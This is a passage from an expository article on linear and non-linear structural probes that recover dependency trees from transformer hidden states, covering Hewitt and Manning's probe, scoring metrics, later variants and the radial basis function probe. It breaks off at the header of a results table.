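# Linear and non-linear structural probes for dependency trees in transformer hidden states

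## What does it mean to find a parse tree inside a language model?

A structural probe is a small trained function that reads a sentence's grammatical tree from the vectors a language model computes for its words. The tree is a dependency tree, in which every word but one is attached to the word it depends on. The probe uses distance, so words that are neighbours in the tree should have vectors that lie close together once the probe has picked out the relevant part of the space. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the method and tested it on ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. Both models had learned from raw text, mostly by predicting words, and were given no trees in training, so any tree in their vectors would be a by-product.

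There is a reason to expect some such by-product. In the sentence "Cats near dogs sleep", the words "dogs sleep" appear together, but the cats are the ones sleeping. A model that has to predict the next sentence will do better if it has linked "sleep" to "Cats". Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explainer of the method, makes this argument with the example of a chef who went to the store and was out of food. The argument only suggests that a model would benefit from tracking who does what, and leaves open whether the result looks anything like a linguist's tree.

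### Hidden states

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers (ELMo is an older kind of network). A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of rarer ones, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In most models a layer makes two changes to each vector, which Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, write out in full. Leaving aside the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors, they come to this:

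h_i ← h_i + A(h_1, …, h_n)_i

h_i ← h_i + F(h_i)

Here h_i is the vector of token i, A is the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and F is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The vector each layer outputs for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer.

A token has one hidden state per layer. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each. The largest of the 13 models probed in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) has 62 layers. Before the first layer, the vector for "dogs" depends only on the word and perhaps its position. Attention brings in information from the other words, and without it a vector could hold nothing about this sentence's tree beyond what the word itself suggests.

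Models differ in which tokens attention can reach. In BERT, every token can attend to every other. In the GPT line, and in all 13 of Chen and Chin's models, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state of "Cats" is therefore the same whatever follows it. Any trace of the link between "Cats" and "sleep" can first appear only in the vector of "sleep".

Before probing, researchers must combine a transformer's token vectors into word vectors, because dependency trees connect words and a rare word may consist of several tokens. Hewitt and Manning average the vectors of a word's tokens, as do Chen and Chin. Treebanks also follow their own rules for dividing text into words (the Penn Treebank splits "don't" in two), so Vigneaux and colleagues match tokens to treebank words character by character and take a weighted average. Averaging may lose information, so Hewitt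 and Manning call their scores a lower bound for BERT.

### Dependency trees and treebanks

In a dependency tree each link joins a word, the dependent, to the word it depends on, its head. One word, usually the main verb, has no head and is the root. For the example sentence the links are:

- Cats–sleep: "Cats" is the subject of "sleep", the root.
- Cats–dogs: "dogs" modifies "Cats", since it tells us which cats.
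- near–dogs: "near" is the preposition that introduces "dogs".

A sentence of n words always has n − 1 links, or edges.

Researchers get their trees from treebanks, which are collections of sentences that people have annotated with their grammatical structure. The treebank's tree for a sentence is called the gold tree and is treated as the right answer. Much of the work on structural probes uses the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. Its annotators marked nested phrases, which researchers convert into dependencies using a set of rules from 2006, under a scheme called Stanford Dependencies. By convention, researchers use sections 02–21 for training, 22 for development and 23 for the final test.

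The other main source is Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project that aims at consistent annotation across languages. It lets researchers ask the same question about parse trees in Basque, Tamil and English. UD's *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release. The next release contains 2.3 million sentences and about 38 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

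The gold tree depends on the scheme, and the example sentence happens to show it. The guideline page Universal Dependencies' *case* makes a preposition a dependent of its noun, which gives the edges listed above. Stanford Dependencies instead puts the preposition between the two nouns: "near" hangs from "Cats", and "dogs" hangs from "near". The edge Cats–dogs disappears and Cats–near takes its place. A probe that recovered the UD tree perfectly would get two edges of three under the older scheme, though nothing about the model had changed. Hewitt and Manning hoped that distances would soften the problem, because the overall shape of the tree stays roughly the same whichever word counts as the head of a prepositional phrase. For a long sentence that seems fair. It does not rescue the individual edge. (All the arithmetic below uses the UD tree.)

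### From distances back to a tree

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. The path from "near" to "sleep" runs through "dogs" and "Cats", so the distance is 3, although only one word separates them in the sentence. The table gives the tree distance for all six pairs of words, next to the output of an imaginary probe and the distances if the sentence were a chain, with each word linked to the next.

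| Pair | Tree distance | Imaginary probe | Left-to-right chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats–dogs | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Cats–sleep | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| near–dogs | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Cats–near | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| dogs–sleep | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| near–sleep | 3 | 1.9 | 2 |

If you know the true distances between words in the tree, you can recover the tree simply by connecting every pair at distance 1. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) state as a proposition that a set of tree distances and an undirected tree determine each other exactly.

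A probe never outputs exact distances, so we need a method that tolerates error. We can use the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by growing the tree one word at a time. Using the imaginary probe's distances and starting at "Cats", the algorithm first adds an edge to the nearest word, "dogs", at 0.8. The shortest link from either of these two words to a new one is near–dogs, at 1.1, so it adds that edge next. The remaining word, "sleep", is 1.4 from "Cats", 1.9 from "near" and 2.3 from "dogs", so the last edge is Cats–sleep. These three edges form the gold tree, even though all six of the probe's distances were wrong.

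Each step in that procedure finds the smallest of several distances, so the tree depends only on the order of the distances. Squaring them all, or taking all their square roots, gives the same tree. Hewitt and Manning train their probe on squared distances because that works better in practice, and they point out that the choice does not affect the trees.

Distance is symmetric, though, so the edges of the recovered tree have no direction. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) notes that a distance probe can predict which words are connected but not which one is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning train a second probe that estimates each word's depth below the root. Work on non-linear probes mostly concerns the distance probe and its undirected trees.

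### Two ways to score a tree

The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS: the share of gold edges that the predicted tree contains. "Undirected" means that arrows do not count, and "unlabelled" that the kind of relation does not either (Universal Dependencies distinguishes 37 kinds). Vigneaux and colleagues pool the edges of the whole test set:

UUAS = Σ_s |E_s ∩ Ê_s| / Σ_s |E_s|

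where E_s is the set of gold edges in sentence s and Ê_s the set of predicted ones. Hewitt and Manning leave punctuation out of the count, as is standard.

The imaginary probe gets all three edges right. A left-to-right chain, guessed without using the model, has the edges Cats–near, near–dogs and dogs–sleep. Only near–dogs is in the gold tree, so the chain scores one out of three, or 33%. The same guess does better on newspaper text, where Hewitt and Manning measured it at 48.9% on the Penn Treebank test set. A UUAS of 50% is therefore almost no evidence of syntax, and comparisons between probes are useful only above about that score.

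The score is so high because English puts most dependents right beside their heads. In Vigneaux and colleagues' edge counts for the test set, prepositions, their objects, determiners, noun compounds and adjectives make up nearly half of the 47,332 edges. Most of these links are short (nine in ten adjectives are within two words of their noun). UUAS counts each edge once, so a probe's score depends mainly on this kind of local link. The links between clauses that make a sentence hard to parse are rare, so a probe can miss many of them without lowering its score much.

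The second score, distance Spearman (DSpr), measures how well the order of the predicted distances agrees with the order of the gold ones, without using the spanning tree. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. Hewitt and Manning compute it for each word against the other words in its sentence, average over sentences of the same length, and then average over lengths from 5 to 50 words. For a four-word example, it is simpler to take all six pairs at once.

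By this measure, the chain scores −0.23, slightly worse than random. The imaginary probe scores 0.74. Its tree was perfect, but it wrongly put "near" closer to "sleep" than to "Cats", an error that lowers DSpr but not UUAS. Even if it had ordered the long distances correctly, it would have scored only 0.93, because the gold distances contain ties and its own do not. On the Penn Treebank, the chain has a DSpr of 0.58, presumably because words far apart in a thirty-word sentence tend to be far apart in the tree as well.

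The two scores can rank the same two probes differently. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found such a case, and they tentatively recommend UUAS. Comparing scores across papers also requires care, because scores depend on the treebank, the layer and the amount of training data. Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with Hewitt and Manning's because all three differ.

### What a probe can and cannot tell

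To run the experiment, a researcher feeds treebank sentences to a trained language model and stores the hidden states from one layer. The model is frozen, so its weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains the probe on the stored vectors, adjusting its parameters to bring its distances as close as possible to those in the gold trees, and scores it on sentences held back from training. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer.

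The probe learns from gold trees, even though the language model never did. Vigneaux and colleagues' training set contains about 800,000 gold edges. This supervision is a problem for the method because a large enough probe could learn to parse by itself. A hidden state holds at least some information about its word's identity and position, and a parser needs little more than that to get started. With enough gold trees, the probe could then score well on a model that had worked out no syntax.

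Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that probes "should not 'dig' for information" but only expose what is already there. They also acknowledge that the field has little agreement on what distinguishes a probe from an ordinary parser, beyond the researcher's purpose in using it. Researchers usually address this by keeping the probe small. Hewitt and Manning's probe is linear, applying a single matrix and then measuring ordinary Euclidean distance. They knew that a deep network in its place was "almost certain to achieve higher parsing accuracies", but they chose the linear probe because they wanted to test one strict claim about the geometry of the space, which a better parser would not have tested.

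But a small probe can miss syntax that the model does encode. According to Stanford NLP's explainer, a probe can't settle whether a model has learned syntax, only whether the model encodes it in a form that this probe can extract. If a model stored its trees along a curved surface, a linear probe might recover only half of them, and the rest would seem to be missing. Non-linear probes might recover more. One such probe replaces plain distance with a radial basis function, a measure of similarity that falls along a bell-shaped curve as two points move apart. Some non-linear probes do produce better trees. Their higher scores could mean that the model's syntax is curved and the linear probe missed part of it, or only that the new probes are better at learning to parse.

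## How does the linear structural probe read a tree from word vectors?

A hidden state holds information about a word's meaning and position as well as its syntax, so the raw distance between two hidden states depends on all three. Hewitt and Manning's probe separates out the syntax with a matrix, B, which is its only parameter and is the same for every word of every sentence.

### The matrix and the distance

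If each hidden state has m numbers, B has k rows and m columns. Multiplying a hidden state h by B gives a new vector Bh of k numbers, each a weighted sum of the original m. The probe's output for words i and j is:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

To measure the distance between two words, the probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, multiplies the difference by the matrix B, and sums the squares of the k resulting numbers. The result is the squared Euclidean distance between the two hidden states after both are multiplied by B.

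Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, (5, 1) for "Cats" and (9, 2) for "sleep", and only the second number was related to the tree. The squared distance between the two vectors is 16 + 1 = 17. If B is the single row (0 1), it keeps only the second number, so the squared distance becomes 1, which is the correct tree distance.

In a real model, the useful information is in combinations of a vector's numbers, so B has to mix them. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested this by training a probe that could only reweight each of BERT-large's 1,024 numbers separately. Its distances had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the gold distances, compared with 0.84 for a probe with a full matrix.

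The probe is called linear because B is a linear map, which can rotate, stretch or flatten the space but cannot bend it. The probe's output, a squared distance, is a quadratic function of the hidden states. If you double the difference between two hidden states, B times that difference also doubles, but the squared distance quadruples.

There is an equivalent way to write the distance, which makes the hypothesis clearer:

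d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (h_i − h_j)ᵀA(h_i − h_j), where A = BᵀB

The matrix A defines an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that fixes all the lengths and angles in a space. When B discards some directions, two different vectors can be at distance zero, so A does not strictly define an inner product in that case. Hewitt and Manning claim that one inner product on the model's space makes the squared distance between any two words of any sentence equal their tree distance.

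Hewitt and Manning call their hypothesis an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge. It is strict because it covers the distance between every pair of words, and a 30-word sentence has 435 pairs but only 29 edges. A parser only needs to find the head of each word, and the paper's reviewers pointed out that one could probe for heads alone. Hewitt and Manning wanted all the distances because they would account for more. For example, a verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them, and in the tree the verb is closer to its subject than to any of those nouns.

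### Training B

The training procedure looks for the B that minimises the average error over all pairs of words:

min_B Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} |d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|

Here s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d_T is the tree distance. A sentence has |s|² ordered word pairs (counting each word with itself), so dividing by |s|² gives every sentence the same weight. Without the division, a 40-word sentence would count about 16 times as much as a 10-word one.

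Take the imaginary probe from the earlier table and treat its outputs as squared distances. Its six errors add up to 2.7. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the loss for the sentence is 5.4 / 16, or about 0.34. Two fifths of this comes from the pair near–sleep, which is not an edge of the tree. The spanning tree was already perfect, but training would go on adjusting B to correct that distance, possibly at the expense of edges elsewhere. (A later design, the perceptron probe, keeps the matrix B but trains it only to get the tree right.)

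Hewitt and Manning fit B by gradient descent. They compute the loss on 20 sentences at a time and move every entry of B slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. They go through the training set up to 40 times, cutting the step size to a tenth whenever the loss on the development set stops improving. To parse a new sentence, they compute the distance between every pair of words and take the minimum spanning tree.

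The method has changed little since then. Chen and Chin use the same distance and absolute error on their 2026 models, with k = 64, but they standardise the hidden states first.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning left open why training on squared distances works better than training on plain distances. Coenen, Reif and colleagues gave a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

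Their construction places the root at the origin and puts every other word one unit away from its head, in a direction perpendicular to every step already used. For "Cats near dogs sleep", this gives:

- sleep: (0, 0, 0)
- Cats: (1, 0, 0)
- dogs: (1, 1, 0)
- near: (1, 1, 1)

To get from "sleep" to "near" you take three perpendicular steps of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the tree distance. The squared distances for the other five pairs also equal their tree distances. The same argument works for any tree, because two words that are m edges apart are m perpendicular unit steps apart in the space. A sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions.

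Plain distance cannot match tree distance for most trees. In "Cats often chase mice", the verb has three dependents, each at tree distance 1 from "chase" and 2 from one another. If plain distances matched these numbers, "chase" would have to be the midpoint between "Cats" and "often", because it is 1 away from each and they are 2 apart. For the same reason, it would have to be the midpoint between "Cats" and "mice". But then "often" and "mice" would be at the same point, and the distance between them would be 0 instead of 2.

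Plain, unsquared distance can match tree distance exactly only when the tree is a chain with no branches. The running example is such a chain (sleep–Cats–dogs–near), so its words could be placed at 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a line.

Coenen and colleagues also prove that 2 is the lowest power that works for every tree. With plain distance, any two dependents of the same head must lie in exactly opposite directions from it, while with squared distance they need only be at right angles. A power between 1 and 2 would require a fixed angle of more than 90 degrees. A few dependents can meet this requirement, but as their number grows, the angle between some pair has to come arbitrarily close to 90 degrees. Powers above 2 also work, though Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting geometry.

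This tells us that an exact fit is possible, and it is a separate question whether a language model has anything like it. One encouraging point is that the model would not need to plan its directions carefully. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so a word could simply take its head's position and add a random step. If the steps are Gaussian in d dimensions, the squared distance between two words is right on average, with a standard deviation of √(2/d) times the tree distance. That is about 4% in 1,024 dimensions and 18% in 64. (The formula in the paper's appendix is different, apparently through a slip.)

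BERT's vectors fit the ideal only loosely. Coenen and colleagues applied the linear probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and measured the average squared edge length for each grammatical relation. Each average should be 1, but they ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. The researchers suggest that BERT may be encoding information that dependency grammar leaves out. Another possible explanation is that the probe fits some relations worse than others.

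The probe can still recover a long edge, because the spanning tree depends on whether an edge is shorter than its competitors. The link between a passive verb and its auxiliary ("was sold") is among the longest in these measurements, yet Vigneaux and colleagues found that it is among the relations a linear probe on BERT-base recovers best. They also found that adverbial clauses, whose edges are among the shortest, are among the relations it recovers worst. The comparison is rough because the two measurements use different sizes of BERT.

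### The depth probe

The depth probe gives the edges their direction. It is a separate matrix trained to predict a word's depth, which is the number of edges between the word and the root. It has the same form as the distance probe but uses one word at a time. The squared length ‖Bh_i‖² should equal the depth of word i, and the loss is the absolute error divided by sentence length. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, and the deeper word of each edge is the dependent.

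In the coordinates above, the squared distances from the origin are 0 for "sleep", 1 for "Cats", 2 for "dogs" and 3 for "near", which are the correct depths. This works because the root is at the origin. If all four points were shifted by the same vector, the distances between them would stay the same but the depths would be wrong. A model could therefore encode the distances without encoding depth, so depth needs its own test.

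In practice, the depth and distance probes overlap in the axes they use. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes for several properties of a word on layer 16 of BERT-large, with all the probes drawing on one shared set of axes. The depth probe used 62 of the axes and the distance probe 126, with 48 common to both. Depth can also be read from very few axes. When they trained a probe to use as few as possible, a single axis gave a correlation of 0.82 with depth, compared with 0.86 for 137 axes.

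*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* combined the distance and depth probes into a parser that produces directed trees. The parser takes the shallowest word as the root, rules out any edge whose head is deeper than its dependent, and finds the best tree among the remaining edges.

### Scores on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning's results on the Penn Treebank test set are below. The last two columns give how often the depth probe finds the root and the rank correlation between its predicted depths and the gold depths.

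| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr | Root found | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo, before any context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of neighbours (Decay0) | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained contextual layer (Proj0) | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
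| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The baselines are meant to contain information that would help a parser, but not the result of any parsing. ELMo's starting vectors depend only on a word's spelling, so they carry no information about its position. With these vectors, the probe scores lower than the chain. It still identifies the root in more than half of sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and spelling often shows that a word is a verb. Decay0 replaces each word's vector with a weighted average over the sentence, in which the weight halves with each word of distance. This adds information about which words are near each other and raises the score to just above the chain's.

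Proj0 is the most important baseline. It passes ELMo's starting vectors through a recurrent layer the same size as ELMo's own but with random weights, so the layer mixes information between words without having learned how to. The probe still reaches 59.8%, 11 points better than the chain. Hewitt and Manning found that the resulting trees were mostly chains with a few simple changes.

ELMo's trained layer scores 17 points higher than Proj0. This is the best evidence in the table that training on raw text makes the vectors encode trees, because the supervision and layer size are the same in both cases. BERT-large scores nearly 23 points higher than Proj0, but that is weaker evidence because BERT is a different kind of network and the table has no untrained BERT.

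These scores come from square matrices, which have about a million entries for BERT-large. Hewitt and Manning then limited k, the number of dimensions that B produces, and found no further improvement beyond 64 or 128 for any of the three models. With k = 64, B for BERT-large has 65,536 entries, a sixteenth as many as the square matrix.

In the perpendicular-step construction, an exact copy of a tree with n words takes n − 1 dimensions, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words, and few newspaper sentences are longer. Different sentences can reuse the same dimensions. The limit of 64 to 128 dimensions may therefore partly reflect sentence length, which would also help explain why it is roughly the same for three different models.

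### What later linear probes add

In later work, Limisiewicz and Mareček kept the linear map but split its matrix B into simpler parts. Any matrix can be written as B = UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and D only stretches or shrinks each axis. Since a final rotation does not change any distances, U drops out of the formula. The probe then rotates the model's space and scales each axis by one number.

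This probe is mathematically equivalent to the standard one and scores about the same. On the English Web Treebank, a UD collection of web text, it reached a UUAS of 82.5% with BERT-large, against 82.3% for the standard probe. Its advantage is that several probes can share a rotation, so comparing their scaling numbers shows which axes each one uses. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one probe on dependency trees and another on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories (a dog is a kind of animal). At layer 16 the two probes had no axes in common. The model seems to represent the two kinds of tree in separate parts of its vector space, at least as these datasets define them.

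The split also makes the probe a little less able to memorise. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained it on random trees, the distances it predicted had a correlation of 0.22 with the distances in those trees, compared with 0.24 for the standard probe.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, added grammatical labels. Their DepProbe keeps B and adds a second matrix, L, which gives each word a probability for each of the 37 UD relations. The word most likely to have the label "root" becomes the root. Prim's algorithm then builds the tree from that word, with every edge pointing away from the root, so the probe needs no depth matrix.

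Across 13 languages, using a multilingual version of BERT, DepProbe got both the head and the label right for 60% of words on average, while a full neural parser got 88%. The parser also retrained BERT, adjusting 183 million parameters against DepProbe's 127,000, so some of the 28-point gap must come from changes to the hidden states rather than from the limits of a linear probe. DepProbe can also help choose training data. Given two treebanks in other languages, its scores correctly predicted which was better for training a full parser 94% of the time.

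In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) use a single matrix, B, for their Polar Probe. They keep the squared distance to decide which words are connected, and use the direction from one word to the other to decide how. A second loss term compares the difference vectors of two gold edges after multiplication by B. It pushes the cosine of the angle between them towards 1 if the edges have the same label and towards 0 otherwise. Averaging the vectors for each label gives its typical direction. To label a new edge, the probe picks the label whose typical direction is closest to parallel with the edge, in either orientation. Whether the edge points along that direction or against it shows which word is the head.

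At layer 16, the Polar Probe got both the head and the label right for 70.2% of edges in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. BERT-large has about a twentieth as many parameters as the other two, but its word vectors can depend on the whole sentence. The paper reports that the Polar Probe nearly doubles the labelled score of the standard probe in Llama 2, but this comparison is not very informative because the standard probe was not trained on labels. The control with a randomly initialised model is more informative, because the Polar Probe could not tell labels apart better than chance there.

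Encoding labels as directions should conflict somewhat with encoding tree distances. In "big red dogs", both adjectives attach to "dogs" with the same label. A perfect polar code would put them in the same direction from "dogs", and the distance code would put both one unit away. They would then land on the same point, at distance 0 from each other instead of 2, and the spanning tree would link "big" to "red". The perpendicular construction avoids this by giving every edge its own direction, but then direction can no longer indicate the label. The Polar Probe's UUAS still matches the standard probe's, so B is evidently a workable compromise between the two codes.

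*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea beyond syntax. It gives models short descriptions of family trees, metro maps and arrangements of objects, and tests whether distance and direction in the hidden states match the relations described. The rank correlation for distance peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and was close to zero in an untrained copy.

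Linear probes still make some basic mistakes with syntax. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the Polar Probe on thousands of sentences like "Cats near dogs sleep". It got more trees wrong than right, because it tends to link the verb to the noun next to it. They suggest that the training data may bias the probe, since most edges there join neighbouring words, or that the model itself may sometimes get the syntax wrong. The tree may also lie along a curved surface in the model's space, in which case any linear map will distort it.

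## How does the radial basis function probe work, and how did it score?

Replacing the matrix B with a neural network would allow a non-linear map, but the network would have many more parameters. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, call that comparison unfair, so they built a non-linear probe with exactly as many parameters as the linear one. They also saw no reason in advance to expect BERT to store its knowledge in a form that suits a linear map.

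The radial basis function probe builds on the structural probe, which learns a distance. Metric learning, the subfield of machine learning that deals with learning distances from examples, has a standard way of making a linear method non-linear. The matrix stays the same size, and only the rule for comparing two vectors changes.

### Measuring distance with a kernel

Write x for Bh_i and y for Bh_j, the two words' vectors after multiplication by B. The linear probe's squared distance multiplies out into three dot products:

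‖x − y‖² = x·x − 2 x·y + y·y

Now suppose we send x and y through some curved function φ first, and measure the distance afterwards. The same expansion gives φ(x)·φ(x) − 2 φ(x)·φ(y) + φ(y)·φ(y). A kernel, κ, is a function that gives the dot product φ(x)·φ(y) directly from x and y, so the distance in the curved space is:

d(x, y) = √(κ(x,x) − 2κ(x,y) + κ(y,y))

We never have to compute φ, or even know what it is. For example, with two-dimensional vectors, the kernel κ(x,y) = (x·y)² expands to x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂², which is the dot product of (x₁², √2x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same expression in y. We therefore get distances in a three-dimensional space just by squaring a two-dimensional dot product. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 apart in the original plane, but all three kernel values are 1, so their new distance is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The kernel merges each point with its opposite, which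 a rotation or stretch could do only by also merging other points on the same line.

Schölkopf's *The Kernel Trick for Distances* gives the usual condition for a function κ of two vectors to be a kernel. The function must be symmetric, and for any points x_i and any weights c_i, the sum of c_i c_j κ(x_i, x_j) over all pairs must never be negative. For two points x and y with weights 1 and −1, that sum is κ(x,x) − 2κ(x,y) + κ(y,y), which is the squared distance between them, so the condition guarantees that no squared distance is negative. Schölkopf also shows that, for distances, the condition only needs to hold when the weights add up to zero, as 1 and −1 do.

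### The four kernels

White and colleagues compared four kernels, which they chose as the ones in common use in metric learning:

| Kernel | κ, with x = Bh_i and y = Bh_j |
|---|---|
| Linear | x·y |
| Polynomial | (x·y + c)^d |
| Sigmoid | tanh(a(x·y) + b) |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) |

The linear kernel reproduces Hewitt and Manning's probe. With the other three kernels, training still adjusts only B. The researcher chooses the constants c, d, a, b and σ beforehand.

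The polynomial kernel lets the probe use combinations of features. Suppose one number in Bh is high for verbs and another is high for words in subordinate clauses. With d = 2, the new space has a dimension for the product of the two, which is high only for verbs in subordinate clauses. The probe can use this dimension, which a linear probe lacks, to move those verbs away from all other words.

The sigmoid kernel maps the dot product to a value between −1 and 1. Large dot products all map to values close to 1, so differences among pairs that are already very similar by that measure can have little effect on the probe.

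Requiring a and b to be positive, as White and colleagues do, does not guarantee that this kernel is valid. They state that it does and cite Lin and Lin's *A Study on Sigmoid Kernels for SVM*, but that paper explains that positive constants are not sufficient and that the expression for the squared distance can be negative. For example, with a = b = 1 and the one-dimensional vectors 1 and 3, the squared distance is tanh(2) − 2 tanh(4) + tanh(10), or about −0.03, which has no real square root.

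Lin and Lin recommend a negative b. If b is negative enough, the sigmoid kernel meets Schölkopf's weaker condition, and if a is also small, it behaves much like the RBF kernel. Their analysis is about classifiers, but distances need the same condition. By requiring a positive b, White and colleagues ruled out the settings in which the kernel was most likely to work.

### The RBF distance

The RBF kernel is a measure of similarity. It is 1 when two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them, r = ‖x − y‖, grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Since every vector has a similarity of 1 to itself, the kernel distance becomes:

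d² = 1 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²) + 1 = 2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²)

This squared distance stays below 2, however far apart two words are. Each word's similarity to itself is 1, and this is its squared length under φ, so φ places every word on a sphere of radius 1. All the similarities are positive, so the angle between two words is always less than 90 degrees, the angle at which their squared distance would be 2. The sphere has infinitely many dimensions because the RBF kernel, with its exponential written as a series, is a mixture of polynomial kernels of every degree, apart from a rescaling of each vector.

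An example shows what happens to a tree. In Coenen and colleagues' perpendicular construction, r² is exactly the tree distance. If we choose σ² = 1/(2 ln 2), about 0.72, then neighbours in the tree get an RBF squared distance of exactly 1, and the formula simplifies to 2 − 2^(1 − r²):

| Tree distance | Linear probe, r² | RBF probe, d² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
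| 4 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.998 |

The RBF probe spreads out the short distances and squeezes the long ones together. The distances are in the same order in both columns, which affects what a higher score can show.

The squeezing affects training because the loss is still the gap between the probe's output and the tree distance. For two words ten edges apart, that gap is always more than 8, since the output stays below 2. The output also responds less as r² grows. Moving a pair from r² = 1 to r² = 2 changes it by 0.5, but moving a pair from r² = 9 to r² = 10 changes it by only 0.002. In the linear probe, a change of 1 in r² always changes the output by 1. Gradient descent adjusts B most where the output responds most, so training the radial basis function probe concentrates on pairs whose r² is already small.

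The table uses squared distances, but White and colleagues write their loss with the plain distance, d, which has a limit of √2, or about 1.41. They probably trained on the squared distance, because they give its limit of 2 and follow the design of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who trained on it. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, say they could not reproduce White and colleagues' probes because the paper describing them did not make the distance calculation clear.

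### Two penalties on the matrix

White and colleagues also borrowed two regularisers from metric learning. A regulariser is a penalty added to the loss to discourage a probe from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Both regularisers act on A = BᵀB, the matrix that defines the linear probe's inner product.

- The Frobenius regulariser, tr(AᵀA), is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. It keeps the entries small.
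- The trace regulariser, tr(A), is the sum of the entries on A's diagonal. It encourages A to have low rank, which means that the probe uses few directions of the model's space.

B amounts to a rotation followed by a stretch along each axis. If λ is the square of an axis's stretch factor, the trace penalty is the sum of the λs and the Frobenius penalty is the sum of their squares. Reducing a λ from 0.1 to 0 lowers the trace penalty by 0.1 but the Frobenius penalty by only 0.01. Reducing a λ from 2 to 1.9 lowers them by 0.1 and 0.39 respectively. The Frobenius penalty therefore mostly shrinks the largest stretches. The trace penalty falls by the same amount whichever λ is reduced, so the λ of an axis that contributes little to the fit tends to go to zero, which removes that axis.

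The regularisers also interact with the RBF kernel. Dividing B by σ has the same effect on the distances as σ itself, so without a penalty the choice of σ doesn't affect what the probe can express. With a penalty on the size of B, a small σ lets the probe reach the same distances with a smaller matrix. The loss for distant words never reaches zero, so it always pushes them further apart, and a penalty on A counteracts this.

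### The experiment

The hidden states came from the final layer of multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The trees came from Universal Dependencies 2.4. White and colleagues tested six languages: Basque, English, Finnish, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had also included Arabic, Czech and Japanese. To make the languages more comparable, White and colleagues took at most 12,000 sentences from the training portion of each treebank. They split these into 80% for training, 10% for testing and 10% for development.

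The design they followed uses random search to choose the number of rows in B, the learning rate and the dropout rate, and keeps the settings with the lowest loss on the development set. Dropout, another guard against overfitting, switches off a random part of the input at each training step. The design also discards sentences with only one word or more than 50.

White and colleagues used paired permutation tests to check whether the differences in UUAS could be due to chance. For each comparison, they randomly swapped the two probes' results, item by item, and recorded the gap between their scores, repeating this 10,000 times. The difference counts as significant (p < 0.05) if fewer than 5% of the random gaps are as large as the real one. The test accounts for chance in which sentences ended up in the test set, but not for variation between training runs.

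### The scores

These are the UUAS results, in per cent, with the gain of the RBF probe over the linear one in the last column:

| Language | Linear | Polynomial | Sigmoid | RBF | RBF gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
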